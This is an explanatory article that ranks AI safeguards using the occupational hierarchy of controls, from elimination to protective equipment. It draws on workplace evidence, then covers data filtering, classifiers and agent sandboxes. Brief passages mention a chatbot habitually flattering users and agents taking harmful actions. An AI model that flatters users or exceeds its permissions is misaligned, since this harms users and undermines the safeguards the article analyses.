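# Ranking AI safeguards by the occupational safety hierarchy of controls

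## What is the hierarchy of controls, and why does elimination come first?

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking that occupational safety specialists use to choose how to protect people from a danger at work. The best-known version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels in order of general effectiveness: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment (PPE). An employer starts at the top and moves down when a level is not feasible or does not protect people well enough. People working on AI safety have borrowed the ordering because it ranks measures by where they act and how far they depend on human behaviour, so it can be applied to different kinds of hazard.

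### Hazard, exposure and risk

A workshop that makes metal parts might wash the grease off them in an open tank of solvent. The solvent is toxic to breathe, so it is a hazard. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The solvent is therefore a hazard even if nobody falls ill. Exposure begins when a worker breathes the vapour or gets the liquid on their skin.

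Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The guide defines that probability as depending on exposure, whether a hazardous event such as a spill occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm if it does. A sealed drum of the solvent in a locked store is therefore the same hazard as the open tank, but the risk is much lower.

According to the Safety Institute of Australia's *Control* (2012), a chapter in a reference work for safety professionals, something is a hazard if eliminating it would eliminate the risk. By this test, a shortage of gloves in a workshop that uses a toxic solvent is not a hazard, because handing out gloves lowers the risk but leaves the solvent as toxic as before.

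### The solvent at each of the five levels

Elimination means removing the solvent from the workshop without replacing it. The firm might change the machining so parts come off the line without grease, or find that a later production step makes the washing pointless. NIOSH prefers this level because "no exposure can occur".

Substitution keeps the washing but replaces the solvent, for instance with a water-based detergent. *Controlling risks*, guidance from British Columbia's workplace regulator, WorkSafeBC, suggests replacing harsh industrial cleaners with ones made with vinegar or baking soda.

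With engineering controls, the firm keeps the solvent but puts a barrier between it and the workers. Peterson's 1973 NIOSH handbook chapter, *Principles for Controlling the Occupational Environment*, gives two main rules for exhaust ventilation: the process should be enclosed as completely as possible, and air should be drawn out fast enough that it flows inward at every opening. While the enclosure is intact and the fan runs, no vapour escapes, whatever the worker is doing. NIOSH adds that a good engineering control stops users from tampering with it and does not make the job harder. A hood that slows the work gives people a reason to prop it open.

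Administrative controls change how people behave around the tank. The firm trains its staff, rotates them so that nobody spends a whole shift near it, and limits who may enter the room. These measures reduce the length, frequency or intensity of exposure.

PPE, here gloves and a respirator, puts the last barrier on the worker's body. Peterson's chapter describes many ways it can fail. Chlorinated solvents ruin neoprene gloves, so someone has to know that the worker needs polyvinyl alcohol ones. A canister gas mask fails if the canister does not match the contaminant or if the air holds too little oxygen, as it may inside a tank. Even a mask with its own air supply protects only if it fits, the reservoir lasts long enough and the regulator works.

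### Why the order runs this way

The argument for the order rests mostly on how each kind of measure fails. According to ISO/IEC, protection that comes from a product's own characteristics is likely to remain effective, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

Trevor Kletz, the British chemical engineer who did most to spread this thinking in the process industries, put it more briefly, as "what you don't have, can't leak". His *Inherently Safer Plants* compares three defences against fire. A water spray is active, because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive and needs no switching on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it down and forget to put it back. If the plant uses a non-flammable material, there is nothing to burn. Dennis Hendershot,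 another chemical engineer, similarly writes in the professional magazine CEP (2012) that nobody can defeat this kind of safety without changing the process itself.

The lower levels also depend more on people. NIOSH ranks the top three levels higher because they control exposure without significant human interaction, while rules and protective equipment take continuous effort from workers and their supervisors. Jensen's *Hierarchies of Hazard Control* puts administrative methods last for the same reason, because safety specialists normally consider humans less reliable than engineering. Even rare mistakes add up with repetition. A hypothetical worker who puts on a respirator 1,000 times a year and fits it correctly 99% of the time will breathe solvent about ten times. Removing the solvent takes a single decision and prevents this exposure until someone brings the solvent back.

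The line between the third and fourth levels is less sharp than this suggests. *Identify Control Options*, a worksheet from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes that a local exhaust system requires training and periodic inspection, so the control still depends on people. Isolation can also concentrate danger. Peterson warns that when someone has to enter a remotely operated process to intervene, the potential hazard may jump from near zero to near certainty. These are all arguments about reliability. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether higher-ranked controls prevent more harm.

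### A preference, with limits

WorkSafeBC, which merges elimination and substitution into one level, tells employers to consider every level because they often work best in combination. It gives the example of firefighters, who cannot eliminate the risk by staying out of a burning building, so they rely on engineering, procedures and protective clothing together.

Car safety shows that how controls work together can matter more than how each one ranks. An airbag works without the occupant doing anything, while a seat belt works only if the occupant fastens it, so the hierarchy ranks the airbag higher. But the Safety Institute of Australia recounts that early US airbags inflated with great force, and that researchers attributed 169 US child deaths to them from 1992 onward. Australian airbags could inflate later and at lower speeds because their designers could assume that people followed the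 rule to wear belts. After years of advertising and police enforcement, more than 97% of drivers and 90% of children wore them. There were no reports of a passenger airbag killing or injuring a child in Australia.

NIOSH says employers must provide PPE while they are developing other controls, when those controls cannot reduce exposure enough, and when nothing else is available. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), from the International Labour Organization, describes a common sequence in which an employer installs some engineering controls immediately and requires protective equipment until better machinery arrives.

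The duty to try elimination first is limited by what is feasible. Many hazards cannot be eliminated because they are what makes the object useful. Jensen (2007), in *Risk Reduction Strategies*, gives the examples of saw blade teeth and dynamite. Hendershot gives the example of petrol, which is hard to imagine making without flammability, though a refinery can still keep less of it on site. ISO/IEC calls for guards whenever safe design cannot "reasonably" remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. Legal duties, which a later section covers, often carry a similar qualifier; one Australian judgment refers to such steps "as are practicable".

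Words like these are open to broad interpretation, and an employer who finds elimination inconvenient can be quick to call it infeasible. The gas that leaked at Bhopal, India, in 1984 was methyl isocyanate, an intermediate product. Kletz observes that the industry stored many such materials because it was convenient, not essential. After the disaster many companies drastically cut their stocks, which most of them could presumably have done before.

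Kletz complained, in a passage CEP reprints, that designers had given no conscious thought to the quantity of hazardous material in a plant and had accepted whatever the design called for. He did not want to ban plants with large stocks. Read this way, putting elimination first requires only that designers check whether a hazard needs to be there before they design a barrier, though this step is easy to skip.

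### Why the design stage matters

Elimination is cheapest early. While a workshop is still being designed, eliminating a solvent may only require changing the drawings. Once the solvent tank is in place, the firm has to buy new equipment, retrain staff and stop production. NIOSH says that elimination and substitution can be the hardest controls to add to an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest during development. According to a University of Washington course for safety staff, elimination can become less feasible once a process is running because of the cost and disruption. A firm that doesn't consider elimination until after construction may therefore truthfully report that it is no longer practical.

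Small design choices can rule out safer options without anyone noticing. Kletz describes a chemical plant that copied an earlier one except that its floors were ten feet apart instead of eight. The extra height was enough to stop the liquid circulating by natural convection. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the layout prevented natural convection from cooling the reactor when the pumps stopped. Later designs with better layouts can remove the heat left after a shutdown without pumps.

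Companies may not adopt a safer design even when it costs little to do so at the design stage. Kletz gives the example of Higee, a compact rotating device that separates liquids while holding far less hazardous material than a conventional distillation column. It could halve the cost of distillation equipment, yet few companies bought it. Plant managers distrusted rotating machinery, and the saving was too small a share of a whole project's budget to justify risking a delay.

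### Substitutes that bring new hazards

Substitution ranks below elimination partly because the replacement can introduce new hazards, as Peterson's account of cleaning solvents illustrates. Petroleum naphtha, once the principal solvent for cold cleaning, caught fire easily. Industry replaced it with carbon tetrachloride, which was cheap, effective and hard to ignite, but turned out to be perhaps even more dangerous to anyone who breathed it. By the early 1970s, other chlorinated solvents were taking over, among them trichloroethylene, methylene chloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane. Peterson judged each of them far less toxic than carbon tetrachloride, although each had hazards of its own.

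Sellers had marketed 1-bromopropane as a replacement for all three solvents because 1,1,1-trichloroethane depletes the ozone layer and the other two are suspected carcinogens, according to NIOSH (2007), a field study at a factory making hydraulic components. Data on human exposure to the new solvent were sparse. *1-BP*, an article from CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, then described case reports of nervous system damage and other health effects in workers who used or made it.

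Substitution has clear successes as well. Peterson credits the switch from white to red phosphorus in matches, which a US tax law forced in 1912, with drastically reducing a hazard to workers and the public. Solvent substitutions go wrong because firms compare a hazard they have studied for decades with one that hardly anybody has studied. Hendershot argues that a process can meaningfully be called "inherently safer" only with respect to a specific hazard, because any change made to reduce one hazard affects others. This applies to elimination too, since the redesigned process may be dangerous in some new way, but elimination doesn't introduce a new chemical.

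### The three-step method

Product designers use a shorter version of the hierarchy, called the three-step method. In Guide 51, the steps are inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. ISO (2003), an earlier machinery standard, gives the same reasons for that order in almost the same words.

| NIOSH level | In the workshop | Nearest step in the three-step method |
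|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Change the machining so that parts need no degreasing | Inherently safe design |
| Substitution | Wash the parts with a water-based detergent | Inherently safe design |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the tank and extract the vapour | Guards and protective devices |
| Administrative controls | Train staff, rotate jobs, restrict entry | Information for end users, including working practices |
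| PPE | Issue gloves and respirators | Information for end users, including what to wear |

Guide 51's steps match the hierarchy of controls only loosely in two places. First, the guide defines inherently safe design as changing a product's design or operating characteristics to eliminate hazards or reduce risks, so a designer can satisfy the first step without eliminating anything. Second, information takes the place of the hierarchy's bottom two levels because a manufacturer does not supervise the buyer. The maker of a household cleaner can only print a warning, whereas an employer can require training and respirators. The guide therefore says that information must not replace safe design or guards that the designer could have applied.

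### Where the ordering came from

The preference for acting at the source is much older than the hierarchy. The British Occupational Hygiene Society's *Timeline* starts in 1726 with Thomas Benson's patent for grinding flint wet, which reduced dust in the pottery trade. Thomas Legge, Britain's first medical inspector of factories, published his principles of control in 1912. One of his axioms, reprinted by the public health blog The Pump Handle (2009), is that a worker can do next to nothing to protect himself until the employer has done everything. Herbert Heinrich took the opposite view. In 1931 he concluded from some 75,000 accident reports that most accidents came from unsafe acts, and safety programmes went on to focus on individual workers' behaviour.

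The Safety Institute of Australia traces the ranked list to the US National Safety Council in the 1950s. Early versions did not include elimination. Peterson's three basic principles in 1973 were substitution, isolation and ventilation, with protective equipment as a form of isolation. A 1976 list starts with substitution and ranks protective devices above good housekeeping and training, which come near the bottom.

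The idea of putting elimination first came from other fields. In 1973 William Haddon, an American injury researcher, published ten strategies for reducing damage of all kinds. The first was to prevent the hazard from being created. Kletz gave his lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" in 1977, three years after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had shown how much hot, flammable liquid such plants held. By 2005 a US national standard listed six levels of control, with elimination first and warnings as a separate level. In *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, Johnson (2024) reminds practitioners that NIOSH's pyramid is one of several versions.

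Jensen objects to the single ranked list because measures were first sorted into categories, which were then assumed to run from most to least effective. He proposes only three ranks (eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, use administrative methods) and treats the strategies within each as equals. Substitution becomes an engineering option instead of a separate rank, since its benefit can range from substantial to minimal, depending on how much less hazardous the substitute is.

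## Do higher-ranked controls prevent more harm in workplaces and hospitals?

Jensen objected that users of the ranked list had assumed its levels run from most to least effective. Researchers can check this assumption by counting injuries. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) made the broadest attempt in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. They found that changes to equipment and surroundings prevented more injuries than attempts to change workers' attitudes or habits, which is consistent with the hierarchy. There is much less evidence that each level is more effective than the one directly below it.

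### The Campbell review

The reviewers included 100 studies, which evaluated 120 safety measures. Sixteen studies were randomised trials. Another 30 compared a group that received the measure with one that did not, before and after the change, without assigning people at random. The other 54 tracked injuries over time to see whether they changed when the measure was introduced. The reviewers rated 38 of the 120 evaluations as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low. They last searched for studies on 9 July 2015. They excluded occupational diseases, so the review covers acute poisoning but not the damage that years of exposure to a solvent can cause.

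Most of the results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of injury with a safety measure in place by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means half the odds. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Measure | Follow-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls, non-randomised studies | Up to 1 year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
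| Engineering controls, one randomised trial | Up to 1 year | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Combined measures for workers and organisation, non-randomised studies | Up to 1 year | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
| Group discussion and counselling | Up to 1 year | 0.67 (0.38–1.21) |
| Teaching | Up to 1 year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Physical training | Up to 1 year | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |
| Inspections and enforcement, non-randomised studies | 1 to 3 years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |

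The 0.28 in the top row pools only two studies, one of a safer bin for used needles and blades and one of a safer knife for opening boxes. The bin study counted injuries from the bins themselves, and the odds of those fell by 82%, but the odds of any injury from a sharp object fell by only 15%. Researchers usually judge an engineering control by the one kind of injury it targets, but they often judge a general safety course by all workplace injuries. Some of the gap between engineering controls and safety courses therefore comes from which injuries were counted. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that effects are harder to detect in studies that count all injuries together, as 44% of theirs did.

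Logging in West Virginia allows a fairer comparison. Some companies brought in feller-bunchers, tree-cutting machines that take over part of the dangerous chainsaw work. The odds of injury at these companies were about a quarter of those in the rest of the industry (odds ratio 0.27). A separate programme in the state offered company representatives eight hours of training, along with site visits and incentives. It had no measurable effect (1.00), although the interval was wide (0.44–2.27).

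### Taking away the decision to use a control

The reviewers conclude that engineering controls were most effective when they did not depend on a worker's "decision-to-use". Their best examples are needles that shield or retract the point. In two studies, hospitals trained staff on the new devices and then removed the old ones, and needlestick injuries fell by 80% and 51%. An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safer syringes and needle-free drips but left the old equipment within reach, and injuries fell by 22%.

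One study followed a community hospital and a medical centre that had bought mobile lifts for moving patients and told staff to avoid lifting by hand. Injuries fell by 44% at the hospital and not at all at the medical centre. Staff seldom used the lifts. Dyreborg and colleagues suspect that the hospital's improvement came partly from staff reporting fewer injuries, because a new policy made each unit pay for its own injuries. In practice, a mobile lift works more like a rule because a nurse has to fetch it every time, though most people would call it an engineering control.

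The statistical evidence for this finding is weaker than the examples suggest. The needle studies took place in different hospitals with different devices, so removing the old stock may not explain the whole difference. When the reviewers pooled the studies that tracked injuries over time, the odds ratio was 0.58 for controls that worked by themselves and 0.55 for controls that needed a worker to act. The second estimate was less certain, but the two are practically the same. The idea fits the case studies and what is known about how controls fail, but no study in the review tested it directly.

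### Training, rules and protective equipment

Teaching on its own did little. A trial of back-care classes among 4,000 US postal workers found no benefit (1.11). Dyreborg and colleagues argue that employers should not expect training to lower injury rates without other, more effective measures, but they warn against concluding that workers do not need it. Some training did work. At a Swedish telephone company, the odds of an accident fell by 40% among drivers given nearly eight hours of instruction, mostly in real traffic, and by 47% among drivers who met three times in small groups to discuss road safety.

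The effect of a law depended on what it required. After US legislation made safer needles mandatory, the odds of a needlestick injury fell by about a third. A US rule requiring training for surface miners produced no convincing reduction in injuries. Inspections and penalties had small effects, but a 5% reduction across a whole industry can prevent more injuries than a large reduction in one factory.

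Even protective equipment could work well if an employer enforced its use. A Norwegian metalworking firm made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. The study had no comparison group, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large and lasting drop.

The review cannot establish the order of the hierarchy's five levels because its categories do not match them. It counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it cannot show whether elimination prevents more harm than substitution. It also classifies double gloves for surgeons and a new firefighters' uniform as engineering controls, though NIOSH would call both PPE. Only two studies examined administrative controls as the review defines them, which is too few to support a conclusion.

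### What hospitals choose, and three objections

Hospital staff trying to reduce a risk mostly choose lower-level controls. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, studied four clinical teams in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) who had learned to search for hazards before anyone came to harm. Two teams worked on the prompt treatment of sepsis and blood clots, and two on medication errors. Using the NIOSH levels, the researchers classified the teams' 42 planned controls as 35 administrative controls, six engineering controls and one substitution.

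The substitution replaced a mixture of devices for preventing blood clots with one standard pump. One engineering control was software that held each prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. Liberati and colleagues also cite an earlier review of hospital investigations into past incidents, in which 78% of the controls were administrative and only 3.3% eliminated a hazard.

Liberati and colleagues think it at least as likely that the hierarchy is a poor fit for hospitals as that hospitals are bad at designing controls. They object that its categories hide large differences in quality. The hierarchy ranks training as weak, whether that means a lecture or a team rehearsing an emergency in a simulator. Their own administrative category includes both a trolley stocked for treating sepsis and a poster naming the month's best performer.

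Liberati and colleagues also argue that a control's fit with the hazard matters more than its level in the hierarchy. If patients are at risk because staff do not know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may help more than new equipment. A control also needs backing from managers and from clinicians whom colleagues respect, but the hierarchy does not take into account whether anyone will carry the control through. The researchers would rather sort controls into types without ranking them.

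Their study counted plans without measuring results, so it cannot show that the 35 administrative controls made patients safer, or that stronger ones would have failed. But some of the Campbell evidence supports their argument. The Swedish telephone company also ran an information campaign for drivers, using films and pamphlets, and the odds of an accident rose by 39%, though the change could have been chance. The campaign, the driving lessons and the discussion groups all rank near the bottom of the hierarchy, but their results differed greatly. Dyreborg and colleagues also found that measures worked better when they were based on good evidence about what caused the injuries, which is close to the argument about fit.

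The objection about organisational support is a weaker argument against ranking. Engineering controls need support too, since someone had to order the removal of the old needles from the wards. But managers make that decision once, whereas a rule about handling needles needs their attention on every shift.

In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at an English mental health trust that had changed how it investigated serious incidents. The new method was meant to look beyond individual mistakes to the wider system. Administrative controls made up 82% of recommendations under the old method and 89% under the new one, although the study compared only seven reports of each kind. Challinor and colleagues argue that engineering controls suit stable hazards and standard processes. A hospital can fit alarms to doors that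 patients might use to hang themselves, but many risks in mental health care depend on how a patient's condition changes and on staff judgement.

Small businesses also tend to choose lower-ranked controls. In a trial aimed at reducing solvent vapours, *Community health worker intervention to reduce worker exposure to volatile organic compounds* (2026), the health workers suggested protective equipment last, as the hierarchy recommends, but 61% of the car repair shops chose it and 3% agreed to eliminate any products. Owners may prefer gloves because they are cheap and require no changes to the business, so how often people choose a control is weak evidence of how well it works.

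### Heat, where clothing came second

The hierarchy's order did not hold for measures that protect workers from heat. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain* (Morris, Jay and colleagues, 2020) drew on 36 systematic reviews and scored each measure's effectiveness from 0 to 3 in the best and worst settings. Cooling the surroundings ranked first overall, as the hierarchy would predict. Cooling garments ranked second, ahead of getting the body used to heat, although the hierarchy usually places clothing that workers must wear at the bottom, below rest breaks and changes to the work schedule.

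| Measure | Usual level | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning | Engineering | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Air- or liquid-cooled garments | PPE | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Long-term acclimatisation to heat | Administrative | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Changed work schedule | Administrative | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Rest breaks | Administrative | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The worst-setting scores show why. Air conditioning works very well in a small room but is almost useless on a building site, while a worker can wear a cooled suit in either place. However, Morris and colleagues rated the suits expensive and disruptive to wear, especially outdoors, and judged acclimatisation, planned breaks and shade more attractive once they considered cost and environmental damage.

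This evidence probably overstates how well the garments work on the job. Most of it comes from experiments on athletes, where researchers make sure that everyone wears the equipment properly, which workers on an ordinary shift often don't. The studies also measured body temperature, heart rate and performance, not injuries, and the reviewers based their scores partly on their own judgement. Even so, air conditioning gives little protection outdoors, because a barrier that cannot enclose the hazard does little, whatever its rank.

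Falls in hospital may be another exception. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (2026) says most attempts to prevent them have relied on administrative controls and PPE, which it describes as the least effective levels. But it also cites a 2022 meta-analysis in *Age & Ageing* which concluded that educating patients and staff can reduce falls.

### Evidence since the Campbell review

Newer reviews have not produced a better test. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which the research institute RAND Europe wrote for the charity, starts where the Campbell search stopped and covers 53 reviews published since 2015. Twelve of these dealt with education and training, and only four with technology and engineering. Most of the reviews that graded their studies rated them poor or moderate, and many studies measured what workers knew about safety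 instead of whether they got hurt. According to several reviews, small or badly designed studies tend to exaggerate effects, which is a reason to distrust the largest reported effects at every level of the hierarchy.

Evidence on occupational disease, which the Campbell review left out, is also limited. *Occupational Contact Dermatitis in the Post-COVID Era* (2026) endorses the hierarchy for protecting workers' skin, but reports that the two strongest prevention trials found essentially no benefit on their main outcomes. *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* (2026) still puts elimination first for substances that cause cancer. Elimination hardly needs a trial because it ends exposure, but trials matter more for lower-ranked controls, which reduce exposure by an amount nobody can predict.

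### A default, not a law

The evidence justifies using the hierarchy as a default. If nothing else is known about them, a built-in barrier is likely to prevent more injuries than a training course. Barriers are likely to be less effective if people can ignore them. The preference for elimination over substitution, and for rules over personal protective equipment, still rests mainly on reasoning about how controls fail.

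The hierarchy is a default that better information can override. There is reason to choose a lower-ranked control when good evidence shows that it works against the particular hazard, or when the higher-ranked control cannot work in that setting. Familiarity and ease of approval are not evidence of either, but the hospital and repair shop figures suggest that people often choose controls for those reasons.

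## What is the hazard in an AI system, and which safeguard belongs at which level?

A firm cannot use the hierarchy until it has named its hazard. This was easy in the workshop, where the hazard was a visible tank of toxic solvent. The hazard in an AI system is more open to disagreement. If a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, the hazard might be the information stored in the model, the answers it gives, the public service built around it, or the person asking. A safeguard's level in the hierarchy depends on which of these the developer treats as the hazard.

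AI companies have given little guidance on this question. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reported that all the companies building the most capable models had published safety frameworks that match safeguards to levels of capability, but had not described in detail any structured way of identifying hazards.

### Four candidates for the hazard

Researchers who worry about catastrophes usually treat a capability as the hazard. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use. They find that the AI safety literature on safety cases focuses on what models can do. On this view, a developer can eliminate the hazard through data filtering, which means leaving selected material out of the training data so that the model does not learn the capability.

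A behaviour can also be the hazard. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, an early model for writing code. The hazards listed include suggesting code that assumes everyone is male or female, and adding further bugs when a programmer's code already contains one. Neither depends on a dangerous piece of knowledge that OpenAI could have removed.

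The third candidate is a feature of the finished product. A model that can write a convincing email does little damage until someone connects it to a mail account, and disconnecting it removes the hazard without changing the model. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that the field of system safety starts from the assumption that technical choices about a model cannot make an AI system safe on their own, so a hazard analysis has to include where and how people use the system.

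Finally, the hazard might be a person with bad intent. Occupational safety already deals with dangerous people in places such as hospitals. *Workplace violence in health care*, from AIHA, a professional association for industrial hygienists, describes OSHA's guidance on protecting staff from violent patients. Transferring a patient with a history of violence to a more appropriate facility is an example of substitution, and barriers are engineering controls. An AI developer can't transfer a would-be attacker. If it filters its training data, that person can still use textbooks or another company's model, so filtering limits what they can do but doesn't eliminate the hazard.

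The Safety Institute of Australia counts something as a hazard if eliminating it would eliminate the risk, but this test does not settle what the hazard in an AI system is. Removing a model's knowledge of weapons eliminates the risk that this model adds. Removing everyone who wants to build a weapon would eliminate the risk of deliberate attack from any source, but no developer can do that. It makes sense for a developer to name a hazard that it could remove itself, since otherwise it has no options to consider at the top level of the hierarchy, elimination.

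Behaviour is often closer to a hazardous event than to a hazard. Feakins and colleagues repeat Guide 51's separate definitions of the two, but list "CBRN capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as a hazardous event. This blurs a useful distinction, since a developer might remove knowledge from a model but can only make an event less likely. Some behaviour is itself the source of harm, though. A chatbot that habitually flatters its users can hurt them even if it has no dangerous knowledge.

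A badly specified goal is a hazard at any scale, because severity is part of the risk rather than the hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether such a goal counts as a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, a threshold that some safety researchers use to define catastrophe. The size of the possible damage affects how much effort the hazard deserves.

### Ordering safeguards by where they act

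Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, apply Guide 51's three-step method to AI. They arrange safeguards by the part of the system they act on:

- **Data:** filtering what the model learns from. This comes first because it acts early and resembles inherently safe design.
- **Model:** behavioural training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and act as its developer intends, and unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove knowledge it has already acquired.
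- **System:** monitoring, filters and other mechanisms around the model.
- **Ecosystem:** documentation, incident reports and other help for people outside the company.

They present this as an attempt to rank safeguards by relative effectiveness, but they doubt that anyone can do so in advance. Early evidence suggests that data filtering can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects but works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If so, the effectiveness of acting at the source depends on the hazard, and a developer has to test it for each one. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an open problem.

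Khlaaf and colleagues recommended reducing risk until it was "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the safety gained against the cost of each measure, rather than ranking safeguards. They proposed four measures against biased code: usage policies, blocked suggestions, documentation and more careful selection of training data. They estimated that together these would lower the likelihood of harm from "probable" to "occasional". Because the estimate covers all four measures together, it does not show whether data selection mattered more than documentation, which a ranking would have to predict.

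Another limitation of using the scheme by Ziosi and colleagues alongside the hierarchy of controls is that a safeguard's location does not determine how it fails. Their system level includes both a filter that blocks an answer automatically and an alert that does nothing until an employee reads it. Disconnecting a model from the web would also be a system-level change, and it eliminates a hazard completely. Their order is more useful as a guide to timing, because a developer has to decide on data filtering before training starts.

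### Two accounts of elimination

Feakins and colleagues put eliminating the hazard first. In their worked example, a model has CBRN capabilities because its training data covered the relevant topics, but they argue that developers cannot design these capabilities out completely because there is so much data. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to train the model's behaviour. Further guardrails and training follow until somebody accountable accepts the remaining risk.

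This argument relies too heavily on the word "completely". A developer that can't find every dangerous document might still remove the worst ones, much as a refinery can keep less petrol on site. The example also moves from elimination to training the model to refuse without considering whether a less capable model would be enough. And the claim that elimination is infeasible seems to conflict with the evidence that Ziosi and colleagues cite about complex scientific subjects. The next section covers that evidence.

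Hillel Wayne, in *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, treats elimination as a question to ask even when the answer will probably be no. As a junior developer, Wayne had two command windows open side by side, one connected to a test database and the other to the company's live one. He typed a query into the wrong window and had to restore the live database from a backup. He suggests that the hazard was a window with unrestricted power over live data, and takes it through the hierarchy:

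- **Elimination** would mean having no live system or no database, which is not practical. Wayne still finds it useful to ask whether a dangerous thing is really necessary.
- **Substitution** could mean connecting the window to a copy of the database, so that deleting everything would lose nothing.
- **Engineering controls** include permissions that forbid deletion, and automatic logouts so that nobody leaves a live window open.
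- **Administrative controls** include a policy that junior staff must not connect to the live system.
- **PPE** might be a red background for live windows, though Wayne doubts that the category fits software.

Wayne's example shows how easily the hazard can shift during the exercise. He names the unrestricted window as the hazard, but his options for elimination would remove the live system or the database. The company could eliminate the window itself by giving nobody unrestricted access, which would be much more practical. Wayne lists a similar measure, keeping junior engineers out of live systems, as an engineering control.

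Wayne distinguishes substitution from engineering controls by saying that "engineering controls can fail, substitutions cannot". For example, someone may set the permissions wrongly, but a window connected only to a copy cannot reach the original. He calls this test imperfect. Replacing the programming language C with Rust, which prevents many memory errors, is a substitution, yet programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections.

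### A rule with two questions

Once a developer has named the hazard, two questions are enough to place most safeguards:

1. **With the safeguard in place, does the hazard still exist?** If it has gone, the safeguard is elimination. If something less dangerous now serves the same purpose, it is substitution.
2. **If the hazard remains, does protection depend on someone's choice each time?** If not, the safeguard belongs at the engineering level. If so, it is administrative, or PPE when the people who must act are the ones exposed.

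The first question follows OSHA, whose worksheet describes elimination as making sure the hazard "no longer exists". The second comes from NIOSH's reason for ranking the top three levels above the rest. Wayne explains the difference: an engineering control takes effort to break, while an administrative one takes effort to follow.

With AI agents, models that take actions such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, the model itself may make the choice. *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026), by the digital agency dxw, points out that a stern instruction in a prompt is only a request to behave and does not enforce a hard stop. Such an instruction is therefore an administrative control, like a sign on a workshop door. Behavioural training is harder to place, and a later section deals with it.

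The rule can place the same safeguard at different levels depending on what counts as the hazard. If the hazard is a model's knowledge of weapons, successful data filtering is elimination. If the hazard is the attacker, filtering is an engineering control, because the attacker remains but the protection doesn't depend on anyone's choice. A developer therefore has to keep to one hazard when comparing safeguards.

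A safeguard's level is also a poor indicator of its strength. Some developers check users' internet addresses to block those in sanctioned countries. The check runs automatically, so it belongs at the engineering level, but users can get around it with a virtual private network, which disguises their location.

### Three hazards at all five levels

The table applies the rule to three hazards. Most of the biological safeguards come from the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The classifiers in the table are separate models that label inputs or outputs, often to block them.

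| | Help with biological weapons | Agent acting on live websites | Companion chat with minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model's ability to give useful help | The agent's power to change real sites | A chatbot that acts as a friend or partner to under-18s |
| Elimination | Filter the relevant material out of the training data | Give the agent no connection to live sites | Leave the companion function out of the product |
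| Substitution | Offer a specialised model with less of this knowledge | Let the agent work on a copy of the site | Offer story games with no romance and no memory of past chats |
| Engineering | Classifiers block dangerous questions and answers | Software outside the model blocks payments and deletions | A filter blocks sexual content, and the app closes after a set time |
| Administrative | Usage policies; staff review flagged accounts | Instructions in the prompt; a person approves each action | A minimum age in the terms of use; staff review flagged chats |
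| PPE | Masks for the public in an outbreak | Bot detection that site owners install | Time limits that the family turns on |

For biological weapons, safeguards at the top two levels can make a model worse at legitimate biology. The Frontier Model Forum notes that removing knowledge about pathogens also removes knowledge that helps with vaccines. It suggests that a developer might make a specialised model that is excellent at medical diagnosis but lacks the abilities needed to make a weapon. It is unclear how well this would stop someone from reconstructing the missing abilities, and the developer would have to maintain several such models to cover different uses.

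Some barriers against biological weapons lie outside AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and refuse any that match. This works whether the buyer got help from a chatbot or a textbook, so it also protects against attackers when data filtering fails. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the law did not require screening in 2025, and some sellers did not do it.

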